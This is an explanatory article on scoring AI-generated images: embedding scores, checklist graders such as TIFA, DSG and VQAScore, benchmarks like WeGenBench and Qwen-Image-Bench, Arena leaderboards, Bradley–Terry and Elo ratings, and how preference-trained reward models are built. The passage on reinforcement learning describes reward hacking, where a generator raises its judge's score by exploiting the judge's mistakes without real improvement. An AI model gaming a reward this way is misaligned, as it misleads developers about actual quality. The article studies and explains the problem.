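# Reward models and AI judges for scoring generated images

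## What does it mean to score a generated image?

A text-to-image model produces an image from a written description, called a prompt. Many of these models use diffusion, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a numerical encoding of the prompt, until a coherent picture emerges (University of Virginia, 2026). A vision-language model (VLM) takes images as input, usually with a question, and produces text.

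People now generate images far faster than anyone could inspect them. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports 4 billion a week from the company's own tools. Other models therefore do much of the grading. In this field, a judge is any model that scores or ranks generated images, and many judges are vision-language models (VLMs).

### Instruction-following and aesthetic quality

Suppose someone types "a red teapot to the left of two green cups on a wooden table". One generator returns a flat, evenly lit picture with the teapot, both cups and the table all correctly placed. Another returns a still life in late-afternoon light, with soft shadows and a convincing glaze on the teapot, but it includes only one cup.

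The snapshot is better at instruction-following, which is how well an image shows what the prompt asked for and leaves out what it excluded. The still life has more aesthetic quality, which is how good an image looks, regardless of whether it matches the prompt. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats these as a judge's two objectives and calls them intertwined. The two overlap when a prompt asks for a watercolour or gloomy light, because the style is then part of the instruction. A single flaw can also hurt both, such as a teapot's spout growing out of its lid.

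A judge that returns one number has to combine instruction-following and aesthetic quality, which means deciding how much of one makes up for a lack of the other. Suppose a prompt asks for a red teapot, two green cups, the teapot on the left, and a wooden table. A snapshot meets all four requirements, so it scores 1 for instruction-following, but it scores only 0.4 for aesthetic quality. A still life meets three of the four, for 0.75, and scores 0.9 for aesthetic quality. If the total is w × instruction-following + (1 − w) × aesthetic quality, the snapshot wins only if w is greater than two thirds, the value at which both images score 0.8.

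Few judges have an explicit weight like this one. A judge trained on human choices learns its weighting from the data. Su and colleagues point out that these data usually consist of two images for one prompt, which often differ in style, visual flaws and correctness at the same time. If a person picked the still life, the record contains only that choice, so we can't tell whether they noticed the missing cup. They may have forgiven it, or they may never have counted the cups.

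### What the scores are for

Developers put scores to three uses, and a judge can be good enough for one of them and fail at another.

The oldest use of image scores is to rank generators. A tester runs each generator on the same set of prompts and averages the scores. Random mistakes largely cancel over many images, so a fairly noisy judge can still produce a sound ranking. But adding prompts doesn't remove a consistent bias towards one company's house style. The leading generators are also close in quality, which is why Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) say in *GenArena* that an ideal judge should agree with human rankings, give the same verdict when it sees the same images again, and be able to tell apart the best current systems.

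In best-of-N selection, a generator makes N images for one prompt c, and the user gets the image x with the highest judge's score, r(x, c). A judge's bias towards particular generators does no harm here, since all the candidates come from the same one. But the judge has to order similar images correctly, which is hard. In *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2026) found that judges agreed with people less often when comparing two images from the same generator than when comparing images from different generators. The top-scoring image is also more likely than the others to be one that the judge overrated, and this problem tends to grow with N.

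Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the generator itself. It makes images, the judge scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the generator so that high-scoring images become more likely. Su and colleagues write the goal as

maximise: average of r(x, c) − β × KL(trained generator ‖ original generator)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained generator's output has drifted from the original's, and β sets how heavily drift counts against the score. In ranking and selection the judge faces ordinary output from a generator that stays as it is. Under RL the output moves towards whatever raises the score, including the judge's mistakes, and the result can be reward hacking, a rise in the score without the improvement it was meant to measure. So RL needs a judge that stays accurate on images unlike any that its makers tested it on. The judge must also be cheap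 enough to run on every training image.

### The families of judge

The simplest family measures embedding similarity. CLIP is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, and its training places a picture and its caption close together in a shared space. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers, an embedding. CLIPScore is the cosine similarity of the image embedding v and the text embedding t:

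cos(v, t) = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

CLIPScore is based on the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the text's vector, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The published score sets negative values to zero and multiplies the rest by a constant. It needs no reference picture and takes very little computation. But it represents the whole scene as one vector, so a picture of a table with one green cup can have a vector very close to that of a sentence about two green cups. Hu and colleagues note that CLIPScore correlates with human judgements but often misses composition errors, such as a wrong count or a colour on the wrong object.

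The GenEval benchmark uses an object detector to locate and label the things in an image, and a program then compares their number, colour and position with the prompt. Checklist graders such as TIFA and DSG turn the prompt into questions ("Are there exactly two cups?") and have a VLM answer them. Both methods give the snapshot full marks and detect the missing cup in the still life, but they reveal little about the light or the glaze.

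A directly prompted VLM can cover both, because the instruction can ask for any kind of verdict, such as a grade from 1 to 10 or a choice between two pictures. Su and colleagues simply asked a VLM "Is this a good image of:" followed by the prompt, and used the probability it assigned to the answer "Yes" as the score. A trained reward model, such as ImageReward, PickScore or HPSv3, has learned from many recorded human choices to return a single number for a prompt and an image.

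### One image or two

Pointwise scoring gives one image a score without a rival in view. Pairwise comparison picks the better of two images shown together.

Ranking eight images takes eight pointwise scores, or 28 comparisons if every image is compared with every other. Pointwise scores also convert directly into pairwise verdicts, because the image with the higher score is preferred, while converting verdicts into scores takes a statistical model. However, pointwise scoring requires a consistent sense of what a 7 means, which pairwise comparison doesn't need.

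Most trained reward models straddle the distinction. They learn from pairs, then score images one at a time.

### From choices to numbers

The statistical model in nearly universal use is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. It gives every contestant a score r and sets the probability of a win by the difference between two scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two items have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen over the other. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring item has about a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, it has about an 88% chance. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The items can be single images, as for a reward model, or whole generators, as on a leaderboard.

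Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same curve with a different ruler:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A lead of 69 Elo points gives about a 60% chance of winning, and one unit on the Bradley–Terry scale equals roughly 174 Elo points. Classical Elo also updates ratings after each game by moving points from the loser to the winner, with more points moving when the result was a surprise. This suits chess players, whose strength changes, but it works less well for a fixed set of generators than fitting all the games at once. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) explains that ratings updated one game at a time never settle on the true values, whereas ratings fitted to all the games at once do, provided true values exist.

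The model gives each contestant a single score, so it cannot represent circular preferences. If people usually choose A over B, B over C and C over A, by equal margins and with each pair compared equally often, the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts even odds for each pair. A generator that excels at lettering but fails at faces also gets a single rating, which depends on how many people asked for lettering.

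### How voting leaderboards work

Arena is the best-known public leaderboard. It started in 2023 as a site for comparing chatbots, and its founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), describes the anonymous, randomised battles that the image version still uses. According to Arena's *How It Works*, a visitor types a prompt, receives images from two unnamed generators and votes for one. The site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the reveal count, and some of the generators are unreleased models under codenames.

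A Bradley–Terry fit turns the votes into ratings. The code, which the company published under its earlier name, LMArena, computes a confidence interval for every rating and reweights the data to rate generators with few battles fairly. Each category board applies the same method to one kind of prompt. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that, since 26 October 2026, image battles inside sessions with an AI agent have also counted towards the image ratings.

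OpenAI's generators lead at the moment, though by less than a ranked list suggests. In the art category on 29 November 2026, Arena (2026) had these at the top:

| Place | Generator | Developer | Rating | Expected share of votes for the leader against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | OpenAI | 1,422 | – |
| 2 | GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst | OpenAI | 1,418 | 51% |
| 3 | GPT-Image-2.5 Flare | OpenAI | 1,391 | 54% |
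| 4 | MAI-Image-2.7 | Microsoft | 1,376 | 57% |

The values in the last column come from applying the Elo formula to the ratings. The four-point gap between first and second place is too small for a user to notice, and the older of the two models is ahead. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of Arena's boards by the Chinese technology site IT之家, recommends treating gaps within the margin of error as ties. Rankings also vary with the prompts. That week, ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 ranked ninth for art prompts and eleventh for all prompts.

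Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, a rival board, shows similar results with quite different numbers. In a version from before the release of GPT-Image-2.6, GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst had 1,195 points and its sibling Flare had 1,189, each give or take 9, and the board listed both as "1–2" rather than ranking one above the other. Sunburst's 1,195 there doesn't conflict with its 1,422 at Arena, because only differences between scores on the same board are meaningful. Each board sets its own zero, and Artificial Analysis does so by fixing one generator, FLUX.2 [dev], at exactly 1,000. Stable Diffusion 1.5, from October 2022, is last on its list with 455. The 740-point gap between it and Sunburst implies that people would choose Sunburst's image about 99 times in 100.

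Companies advertise their leaderboard rankings. In August, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) announced a gain of 79 points over the previous version. The improvement is real, but the rating formula implies that people would pick the new version over the old one only about 61% of the time.

### Why human votes are the usual standard

A machine can often check an answer in mathematics or programming, but Hu and colleagues observe that images are hard to verify automatically. For aesthetic quality, there is little evidence beyond viewers' reactions. Li and colleagues therefore call human evaluation the gold standard, and researchers rate an AI judge mostly by how often it agrees with people.

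Human preference votes are a weaker standard for instruction-following. The number of cups on a table is a matter of fact, and a careful count is better evidence than a quick vote between two attractive pictures. Arena voters do have the advantage of having written the prompt and knowing what it was for, but they make a single overall choice and aren't asked to explain it.

Paid annotation gives researchers more control. Hu and colleagues paid three professional annotators $85 an hour each to compare every pair of images without knowing which generator had made which, and to rate their overall preference on a seven-point scale. The team then removed pairs if the ratings differed widely, the average was near the middle of the scale, or the vote was tied, which left about half of the pairs. "Human preference" in such a test set therefore means clear preference, and a judge's accuracy on it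 is little evidence of how well the judge handles pairs where people's preferences are less clear.

Neither method produces nearly enough scores for the number of images that need them. Arena's text-to-image page showed 953,510 votes at the end of November 2026. Users of OpenAI's tools create 4 billion images a week, so they make that many images in under two and a half minutes.

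## How does a checklist measure whether an image follows its prompt?

A checklist breaks a prompt into small factual questions and scores an image by how many of the answers match the prompt. The idea comes from work on automatic summaries, where researchers checked whether a summary gave the same answers to questions as the original text.

### From TIFA to VQAScore

*TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) brought the method to images by treating the prompt as a summary of the picture. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 lists the elements of the prompt and sorts each into one of 12 categories, such as colour, counting or material. It then writes two questions per element. For "three" in "a photo of three dogs", the questions are "are there three dogs?", with "yes" as the expected answer, and "how many dogs are there?", with the numbers 1 to 4 as choices.

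GPT-3 sometimes wrote bad questions, so a second language model, UnifiedQA, is used to filter them. UnifiedQA reads the prompt without any image and answers each question, and the filter keeps a question only if the two models' answers match. For a prompt about a wet dog on a beach next to the ocean, GPT-3 wrote "What type of place is this?" twice, once with "beach" as the right answer and once with "ocean". The filter can keep at most one of these, because UnifiedQA's answer can't match both. When people checked 1,000 questions that had passed the filter, they found only 7 unreasonable.

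A VLM then answers the remaining questions from the image:

TIFA score = number of expected answers / number of questions

The TIFA benchmark has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions, about six per prompt. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human judgements, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A TIFA score also comes with a list of wrong answers, so a developer can see, for example, that a generator handles colour well but counting badly.

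Later that year, in *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023) tried to fix several faults in such lists. Some questions covered two facts at once, so a "no" to "is there a blue motorcycle?" could mean that the motorcycle was red or that there was none. Others repeated each other or concerned things the prompt never mentioned. VLMs also gave contradictory answers, such as that there was no motorcycle and that the motorcycle was blue.

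The Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG) method is named after the philosopher Donald Davidson, whose work inspired how it splits a sentence into the smallest statements that can be true or false. A language model first lists these statements. Each one describes an object, a property of an object, a relation between two objects, or a feature of the whole image such as bright lighting. The model then turns every statement into a yes-or-no question and records which questions depend on others. For example, "Is the motorcycle blue?" depends on "Is there a motorcycle?", so the vision-language model (VLM) skips the first question if the answer to the second is no.

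In a manual check on 30 prompts, 96.5% of DSG's questions covered a single fact, compared with 78.5% of TIFA's, and 97.5% were unique, compared with 65.4%. The second gap is partly deliberate, because Hu and colleagues designed TIFA to ask about each element twice so that the score would depend less on wording. Cho and colleagues object that repeats give one part of the prompt extra weight. This happens when TIFA's filter removes one question about an element but keeps both questions about another. DSG still produced some questions that an image can't answer, such as whether an enclosure belongs to the giraffes in it.

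VQAScore, which Lin, Pathak and colleagues introduced in 2024, does away with the list. It puts the whole prompt into one question, "Does this figure show [prompt]? Please answer yes or no", and uses the probability that the VLM assigns to "Yes":

VQAScore(x, c) = P("Yes" | image x, question about prompt c)

Su and colleagues' "Is this a good image of:" judge works the same way with different wording. The score can take any value between 0 and 1, so two images that tie on a checklist will usually get different VQAScores, and no requirement is left out because a question writer overlooked it. But a score of 0.6 doesn't show whether the colour or the count is wrong, and no rule sets how much a missing cup should lower the score.

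GenEval, by Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), checks images with an object detector instead of questions. Its prompts follow templates, such as a number of objects, an object in a given colour, or one object beside another. It determines positions from the coordinates of the detector's boxes and colours with a separate classifier, and an image passes only if every check succeeds. The rules are explicit and easy to repeat, but they work only for objects the detector can recognise. These are the 80 everyday categories of a dataset called COCO, which include cups but not teapots. Hu and colleagues similarly objected that DALL-Eval, an earlier detector-based test, covered objects, counts, colours and positions but missed activities, materials, weather and much else that people put in prompts.

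### One prompt worked through

DSG's rules turn the earlier prompt, "a red teapot to the left of two green cups on a wooden table", into nine questions. Suppose a generator produces an image of two green cups on a wooden table, but with a red apple where the teapot should be, and a VLM gives the answers below.

| No. | Question | Needs a "yes" to | VLM's answer | Points with the dependency rule |
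|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is there a teapot? | – | no | 0 |
| 2 | Is the teapot red? | 1 | yes | 0 |
| 3 | Are there any cups? | – | yes | 1 |
| 4 | Are there exactly two cups? | 3 | yes | 1 |
| 5 | Are the cups green? | 3 | yes | 1 |
| 6 | Is the teapot to the left of the cups? | 1 and 3 | yes | 0 |
| 7 | Is there a table? | – | yes | 1 |
| 8 | Is the table wooden? | 7 | yes | 1 |
| 9 | Are the cups on the table? | 3 and 7 | yes | 1 |

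The VLM has mistaken the apple's colour and position for the teapot's. If every answer counts, the image scores 8/9, or 0.89. Under the dependency rule, questions 2 and 6 get no credit because there is no teapot, so the score falls to 6/9, or 0.67.

The still life from the first section, which is missing only the second cup, fails just question 4 and scores 0.89 with or without the rule. Leaving out the teapot instead lowers the score by the same amount without the rule, but by three times as much with it.

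This depends on how the tester counts the skipped questions. If the tester drops them from the average instead of counting them as failures, the image without a teapot scores 6/7, or 0.86, and most of the penalty disappears.

The score also depends on how finely the prompt is divided. The still life scores 0.75 on the four requirements counted in the first section, but 0.89 on nine questions about the same prompt. Scores from different checklists are therefore not comparable, even for the same image.

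### How grader errors add up

Suppose a VLM answers each question correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent. A long prompt with 18 questions then gives a perfect image a perfect score with probability

0.95^18 ≈ 0.40

Six in ten perfect images would lose at least one point. For a perfect image to have a 95% chance of a full score, the VLM would need to answer about 99.7% of the questions correctly.

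An average score is less sensitive to judging errors than an all-or-nothing verdict, but it can still rank two images incorrectly, which matters because best-of-N selection consists of such comparisons. With 18 questions and 95% accuracy again, a perfect image scores higher than an image with one real fault about 64% of the time, ties with it 23% of the time, and scores lower 13% of the time.

Ranking generators is easier. If the judge answers 95% of questions correctly, whether the true answer is yes or no, a generator that truly satisfies a share p of all questions has an expected score of 0.95p + 0.05(1 − p), or 0.05 + 0.9p. Two generators with true rates of 97% and 90% would score about 92% and 86%. The gap shrinks by a tenth, but the order stays the same, and with thousands of questions the random error nearly disappears.

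In practice, a VLM's errors are not independent. Cho and colleagues found that the VLMs of 2023 could handle some categories of question and failed at others, so a VLM will make several errors on a prompt that produces many questions from the hard categories. The dependency rule can also make one wrong answer lose several points. In the teapot example, a false "no" to "are there any cups?" cancels four further questions, and a perfect image's score drops to 4/9.

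### WeGenBench: a 0 or 1 for every item

*WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the Chinese company Tencent, follows the DSG pattern closely. Its checklist has nearly 18,000 questions, 2 to 20 per prompt. About a third concern whether an object is present, and a fifth concern attributes such as colour and number. The rest cover positions, lettering, style, setting, actions, and things that an English prompt rules out.

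The grader is Qwen3.5-397B, a large VLM from Alibaba. It receives the image, one question and a page of instructions. It must answer 1 if the visual evidence would lead most people to the same conclusion, and 0 if the evidence is insufficient or ambiguous. It must look for the object first. If the object, such as a teapot, is missing or unrecognisable, every question about its colour, material, position or action gets 0.

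Much of the rest settles borderline cases. A perfume bottle and its reflection in a mirror count as one bottle. Left and right are from the viewer's perspective, unless the question specifies a person's left or right hand. Orange doesn't count as red, but a brownish dark red does. These rules make verdicts more consistent, but they are also decisions about what a prompt means, which a user might have made differently.

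Each question i has a weight w_i and an answer a_i of 0 or 1. The score for one prompt is

Σ w_i a_i / Σ w_i

and the generator's score is the plain average over prompts, which stops long prompts from dominating. Of the 18 generator set-ups in the test, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2 came first with 0.97, and the lowest score was 0.86.

To validate the checklist, Liang and colleagues took two images from different generators for each of 2,000 prompts and asked human experts which followed the prompt better, with ties allowed. When the checklist picked a winner, it matched the experts 66% of the time. It was more reliable at ranking generators, as the error arithmetic predicts. Its ranking of 16 generators had a correlation of 0.87 with the experts' ranking, and the two rankings placed a generator 1.75 places apart on average. VQAScore did almost as well on both measures.

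### Qwen-Image-Bench: 56 criteria and a trained judge

Leading generators now do so well on basic prompt-following tests that the tests barely separate them. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-Bench*, give this as one reason for grading much more than the prompt's contents. They wrote 56 criteria with professional artists, in five groups: quality, aesthetics, alignment with the prompt, real-world fidelity and creative generation. The same criteria apply to all 1,000 prompts, so they are closer to a rubric than to a checklist written for one prompt. For example, the Qwen criterion for counting is whether the number of objects matches the prompt, while a DSG-style list would contain a specific question such as "are there exactly two cups?"

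The judge, Q-Judger, sees the prompt, the image and the criteria for one group. It gives each criterion one of four grades:

| Grade | Meaning | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 0, fail | A clear defect that noticeably lowers quality | 0 |
| 1, pass | No defect; meets basic expectations | 60 |
| 2, excel | Exceptional work, with something concrete to point to | 100 |
| N/A | The criterion doesn't apply to this prompt or image | left out |

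Li and colleagues set a pass at 60 instead of 50 because they think users care more about the step from unacceptable to acceptable than about the step from acceptable to excellent.

The points for each criterion are then averaged into scores for 23 sub-capabilities, which are averaged into five group scores and then one overall score. For example, an image might fail one of the six criteria in the quality group for impossible shadows, earn an "excel" for clean edges, and pass the other four. Realism averages 0 and 60, for 30. Detail averages 60, 100 and 60, for 73.3. Resolution has a single criterion and gets 60. The group score is the average of the three, 54.4. The resolution criterion has a third of the weight in that score and edge clarity has a ninth, only because resolution is the sole criterion in its sub-capability and edge clarity is one of three.

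Q-Judger differs from WeGenBench's grader in its training. The team started from Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller VLM, and trained it on more than 130,000 prompt-image pairs. Eighty annotators with art-academy degrees had graded the pairs criterion by criterion, without seeing the generator's name. At least three people graded each pair.

Q-Judger's training lets its checklist cover aesthetic quality, including composition, colour harmony, lighting, anatomy, emotional expression and control of style. Several of these require taste. Counting can't determine, for example, whether a composition is balanced and pleasing. Q-Judger has learned to judge this from thousands of artists' verdicts, whereas a general VLM would rely on its own idea of "pleasing".

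To validate the judge, senior experts rated images from 18 generators on a scale of 1 to 10 for each group. With Chinese prompts, the judge's ranking of the generators correlated with the experts' at 0.92 overall and 0.89 for both aesthetics and alignment. With English prompts, the correlations were 0.90 overall, 0.90 for aesthetics and 0.86 for alignment.

These are strong results for ranking, but the task was made easier by how widely the generators differed in quality. The experts' average ratings ran from 2.4 for the weakest to 9.1 for the strongest. Generators closer in quality were harder to rank. The experts clearly preferred Google's Nano Banana Pro, rated 8.63, to OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, rated 7.43, but Q-Judger scored GPT Image 1.5 slightly higher, at 59.65 against 59.45. Correlations between rankings also don't measure how often the judge is right about a single image.

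### What the questions leave out

A question writer who works only from the prompt can cover only what the prompt contains. Someone who asks for a farm worker in 1970s China, for example, expects clothes of the period without describing them. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with SearchGen-Bench, a set of prompts that depend on outside knowledge. A language model first chooses a piece of knowledge that generators probably lack, then writes a prompt that requires it. The unstated requirement is therefore known in advance, though the method still covers only the gaps that the question writer thought of. One prompt places the Chinese celebrity Yang Chaoyue in a 1970s field with a long-handled hoe. Its checklist includes whether the clothing and setting fit a rural commune of that time, and the judge receives reference photographs of the clothes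 and the face. The leading open generators scored between 21 and 28 out of 100 on the benchmark, far below their results on ordinary tests.

Other expectations apply to almost every picture but go unstated in prompts, such as hands with five fingers and shadows that fall away from the light. Qwen-Image-Bench checks these with standing criteria for anatomy and physical logic, and the grades are low. With Chinese prompts, no generator scored above 20.9 out of 100 for anatomy. Since a pass is worth 60, every generator failed on at least 65% of the images graded for anatomy. Yet the experts gave the best generator 9.19 out of 10 for aesthetics, the group that includes anatomy. Either the experts forgave many faults or the judge is stricter than they are, and a ranking correlation can't show which.

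A fixed list can also omit something the prompt states outright. Tongyi Lab's *Beyond Basic Generation*, the announcement of Qwen-Image-Bench, shows sample prompts with the criteria each one tests. One prompt is for a pixel-art game scene with a fountain, a weapon shop, an inn and three characters. Its seven criteria include text accuracy and game design but not quantity. If the image were scored only on those seven, a fourth character would not lower its score.

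That fourth character is an example of a wider problem, which is that images can include things the prompt didn't ask for. Every question in a DSG-style list comes from the prompt, and Cho and colleagues require that the questions cover nothing else. If the image also showed a cat asleep beside the teapot, all nine answers would stay the same. Exact counts detect extra cups, and WeGenBench's negative questions detect things the prompt explicitly forbids, but neither would detect the cat. This leniency is more serious when the score is also used as a training reward.

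Testers have had more success measuring narrow kinds of unwanted additions. *VIF-Bench* (Oshima, Yoshimura and colleagues, 2026) studies generators that take layout boxes and arrows as part of their instructions and sometimes paint these marks into the finished picture. It gives one score for following the instructions and another, called "cleanliness", for the absence of leftover marks. Among the stronger generators, those that followed instructions better tended to leave more marks, and a single score would have hidden this trade-off.

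WeGenBench measures lettering by recall, the share of the requested characters that appear in the image, and precision, the share of the characters in the image that were requested. Nano Banana 2 had a recall of 0.82 and a precision of 0.43, so more than half of the characters it produced were wrong or surplus. Precision works for lettering because software can transcribe all the text in an image, but there is no comparable list of everything else in the picture.

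Weighting every question equally is another simplification, because most users care more about the teapot than the wood of the table. The dependency rule happens to help, since a missing object also fails every question about its properties, but an important object with no described properties gets no extra weight. WeGenBench and SearchGen-Bench assign explicit weights. For the Yang Chaoyue prompt, SearchGen-Bench gives 0.4 to her likeness, 0.4 to historical accuracy and 0.2 to atmosphere. An image that gets everything right except her face would score 0.6 on this rubric, against 0.67 with equal weights. The overall score then averages the rubric with up to nine other components, so the choice of weights changes the total by less than a point.

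A veto has a stronger effect than a weight. WeGenBench grades aesthetic quality separately, and it caps an image's level there if the structure is faulty, for instance if a limb is deformed, however good the light and colour are. Someone has to judge what matters when setting either weights or vetoes, which is why some researchers prefer to learn rubrics from recorded human choices.

An image can also pass every item on the checklist and still look wrong as a whole. The teapot could be the size of a house, or the cups could look pasted onto the table. Liang and colleagues call such checklist verdicts "locally correct but globally suboptimal". They therefore trained a second judge, a VLM, on expert reviews. It considers the whole image, writes an assessment, lists deductions with penalty points and gives a grade from 1 to 10. On the same pairs of images, it agreed with the experts 71% of the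 time, compared with 66% for the checklist. Its ranking of generators had a correlation of 0.91 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.87 for the checklist. The team reports both scores because the checklist is better at locating a specific fault.

The two benchmarks grade aesthetic quality differently. Liang and colleagues tried splitting beauty into multiple-choice questions but abandoned the format because the fixed options lost too much of the detail the VLM could detect and often pushed the totals to extremes. They instead compared each image with reference pictures of known quality, and the resulting ranking of generators had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts' ranking. Li and colleagues kept the itemised format and reached a correlation of about 0.9. These figures don't show which format is better, because the experts, prompts and generators differed. Training may explain much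 of the difference, since WeGenBench used a general VLM and Q-Judger was trained on 130,000 expert-graded examples.

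## How is a reward model trained on human comparisons?

Most reward models learn from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two images and a label showing which image someone preferred. These are much simpler than the data used to train Q-Judger, for which artists graded every image on each criterion. A person can label a pair in a few seconds, so research teams have collected hundreds of thousands of them.

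### Collecting prompts and images

A team first needs prompts like the ones people type. Several teams have used DiffusionDB, a public collection of 1.8 million prompts from users of the generator Stable Diffusion. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) found in *Human Preference Score v2* that about 15% of these prompts included the name of the fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski and 28.5% included "artstation", the name of an art website. A generator may not respond to names that were missing from its training data, so the team had ChatGPT rewrite each prompt as one plain sentence, without words about light, sharpness or artists. The new prompts were easier for annotators to understand, but fewer of them included style as part of the instruction.

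For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) instead built a web app where people typed their own prompts and judged the resulting images. Like Arena's voters, these users knew what they had wanted. Some prompts recurred often, so the team gave each comparison less weight the more often its prompt appeared.

Generators then produce two or more images for each prompt. A ranking of k images contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so ranking four images yields 6 pairs and ranking nine yields 36. Wu and colleagues trained on 107,515 rankings of four images, or 645,090 pairs. The pairs within a ranking aren't independent, since an annotator who misreads the prompt will get several of them wrong.

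### Choosing, ranking and filtering

The Pick-a-Pic app shows two images, and the user picks one or declares a tie. The app then replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the user chooses again. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used a slower procedure, in which annotators first rated each image from 1 to 7 for its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its overall quality. They then sorted the prompt's four to nine images into five slots from best to worst, with at most two images in a slot.

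People often disagree about which image is better. ImageReward's annotators agreed with each other on only about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Teams therefore screen both the annotators and their votes. Kirstain and colleagues banned users who judged implausibly fast. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) admitted only annotators who matched professional artists' judgments on at least 16 of 20 pairs. Between 9 and 19 people then compared each pair, and the team trained only on pairs with a confidence level above 95%.

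### Fitting the scorer

The scorer starts as an existing network, called the backbone, which already converts images and text into useful numbers. In most designs a small added network, the reward head, turns those numbers into one score, r. For each preference pair, training tries to reduce

loss = −log σ(r_winner − r_loser)

Here σ(r_winner − r_loser) is the Bradley–Terry probability of the choice people made. The loss is near zero when this probability is close to one, and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

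Suppose people preferred the plain snapshot of the teapot and two cups to the still life with one cup, but the scorer gives the still life the higher score.

| | Snapshot (winner) | Still life (loser) | Difference | Probability of the real choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 0.50 | 1.50 | −1.00 | 27% | 1.31 |
| After the correction | 1.23 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 61% | 0.49 |

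The slope of the loss determines the correction. It raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by an amount proportional to the probability that the scorer gave to the wrong outcome, which is 0.73 here. The table uses a step size of 1, so each score moves by 0.73. A second correction would move them by only 0.39, because the scorer now gives the wrong outcome a lower probability. Real training adjusts the network's weights in much smaller steps. Each adjustment also changes the scores of other images with similar features, which is how the scorer learns to score images that nobody has compared.

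Adding 10 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so scores from different reward models, like ratings from different leaderboards, can't be compared.

The loss can also capture how divided voters are if training includes every vote. If 60% of voters choose A over B, the average loss is lowest when r_A − r_B = log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, the difference that predicts a 60% chance for A. If the team records only that A won, the loss keeps falling as the score gap widens, and training treats a narrow win the same as a unanimous one. A strict filter like HPSv3's avoids this by dropping narrow wins, but then the scorer isn't trained on close pairs. Kirstain and colleagues kept ties and gave each image half a win, so the loss for a tied pair is lowest when the two scores are equal.

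Some papers describe their loss as a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the human choice and the predicted one. The supplement to *HPSv3* shows that, when one image clearly wins, this reduces to the same formula.

### ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 and MPS

The best-known reward models of 2023 and 2024 share this loss but differ in their backbones, their data and what annotators were told to look for.

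| Model | Year | Backbone | Human choices | What people had to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 2023 | BLIP | 136,892 | Fidelity, harmlessness and match to the prompt, with the match usually last |
| PickScore | 2023 | CLIP | 583,747 | Which image they preferred for their own prompt, or a tie |
| HPSv2 | 2023 | CLIP | 798,090 | Looks and match to the prompt, with looks first in a conflict |
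| MPS | 2024 | CLIP | 918,315 | Aesthetics, match to the prompt, detail and overall preference |
| HPSv3 | 2025 | Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.17 million | Overall preference, considering detail, artistry, aesthetics and other qualities |

ImageReward uses BLIP, another network trained on captioned pictures. Unlike PickScore and HPSv2, it combines the text and image features before computing the score. Xu and colleagues trained BLIP and CLIP backbones on the same comparisons, and BLIP reached 65.1% accuracy, compared with 63.0% for CLIP. Both tended to memorise the dataset because it was small, and freezing some of BLIP's layers helped.

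ImageReward's annotation guide says that for most tasks "fidelity and harmlessness are more important than image-text alignment". Fidelity means that things have the right form. For example, Spider-Man should have two legs. Alignment takes priority only if one image matches the text clearly better and is just slightly worse in other respects.

HPSv2's guide states more bluntly that an image should win, even if its rival fits the prompt better, when it is more attractive and faithful to reality or when the rival is badly distorted or blurred. For the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head", it ranks a cat with elf ears above a blurry, malformed one. Annotators should give the prompt more weight when the images look about equally good.

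Pick-a-Pic's users had no such guide, but Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often chose prettier images than plain CLIP did, sometimes even when those images followed the prompt less closely.

*Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) introduced MPS, a single network that gives an image separate scores for aesthetics, match to the prompt, detail and overall preference. For each score, a mask removes the prompt words that are irrelevant to that quality, and the network scores the image against the remaining words.

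### HPSv3: a stronger backbone and a wider range of images

Earlier datasets consisted mostly of images from Stable Diffusion and generators of similar age. Ma and colleagues used images from 16 generators, old and new, and 57,759 high-quality photographs as examples of the highest quality. A VLM captioned each photograph, and generators made images from the captions for comparison. The dataset has 1.08 million images and 1.17 million comparisons. The final training set had about 1.5 million pairs, including 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic and 120,000 from ImageReward's data.

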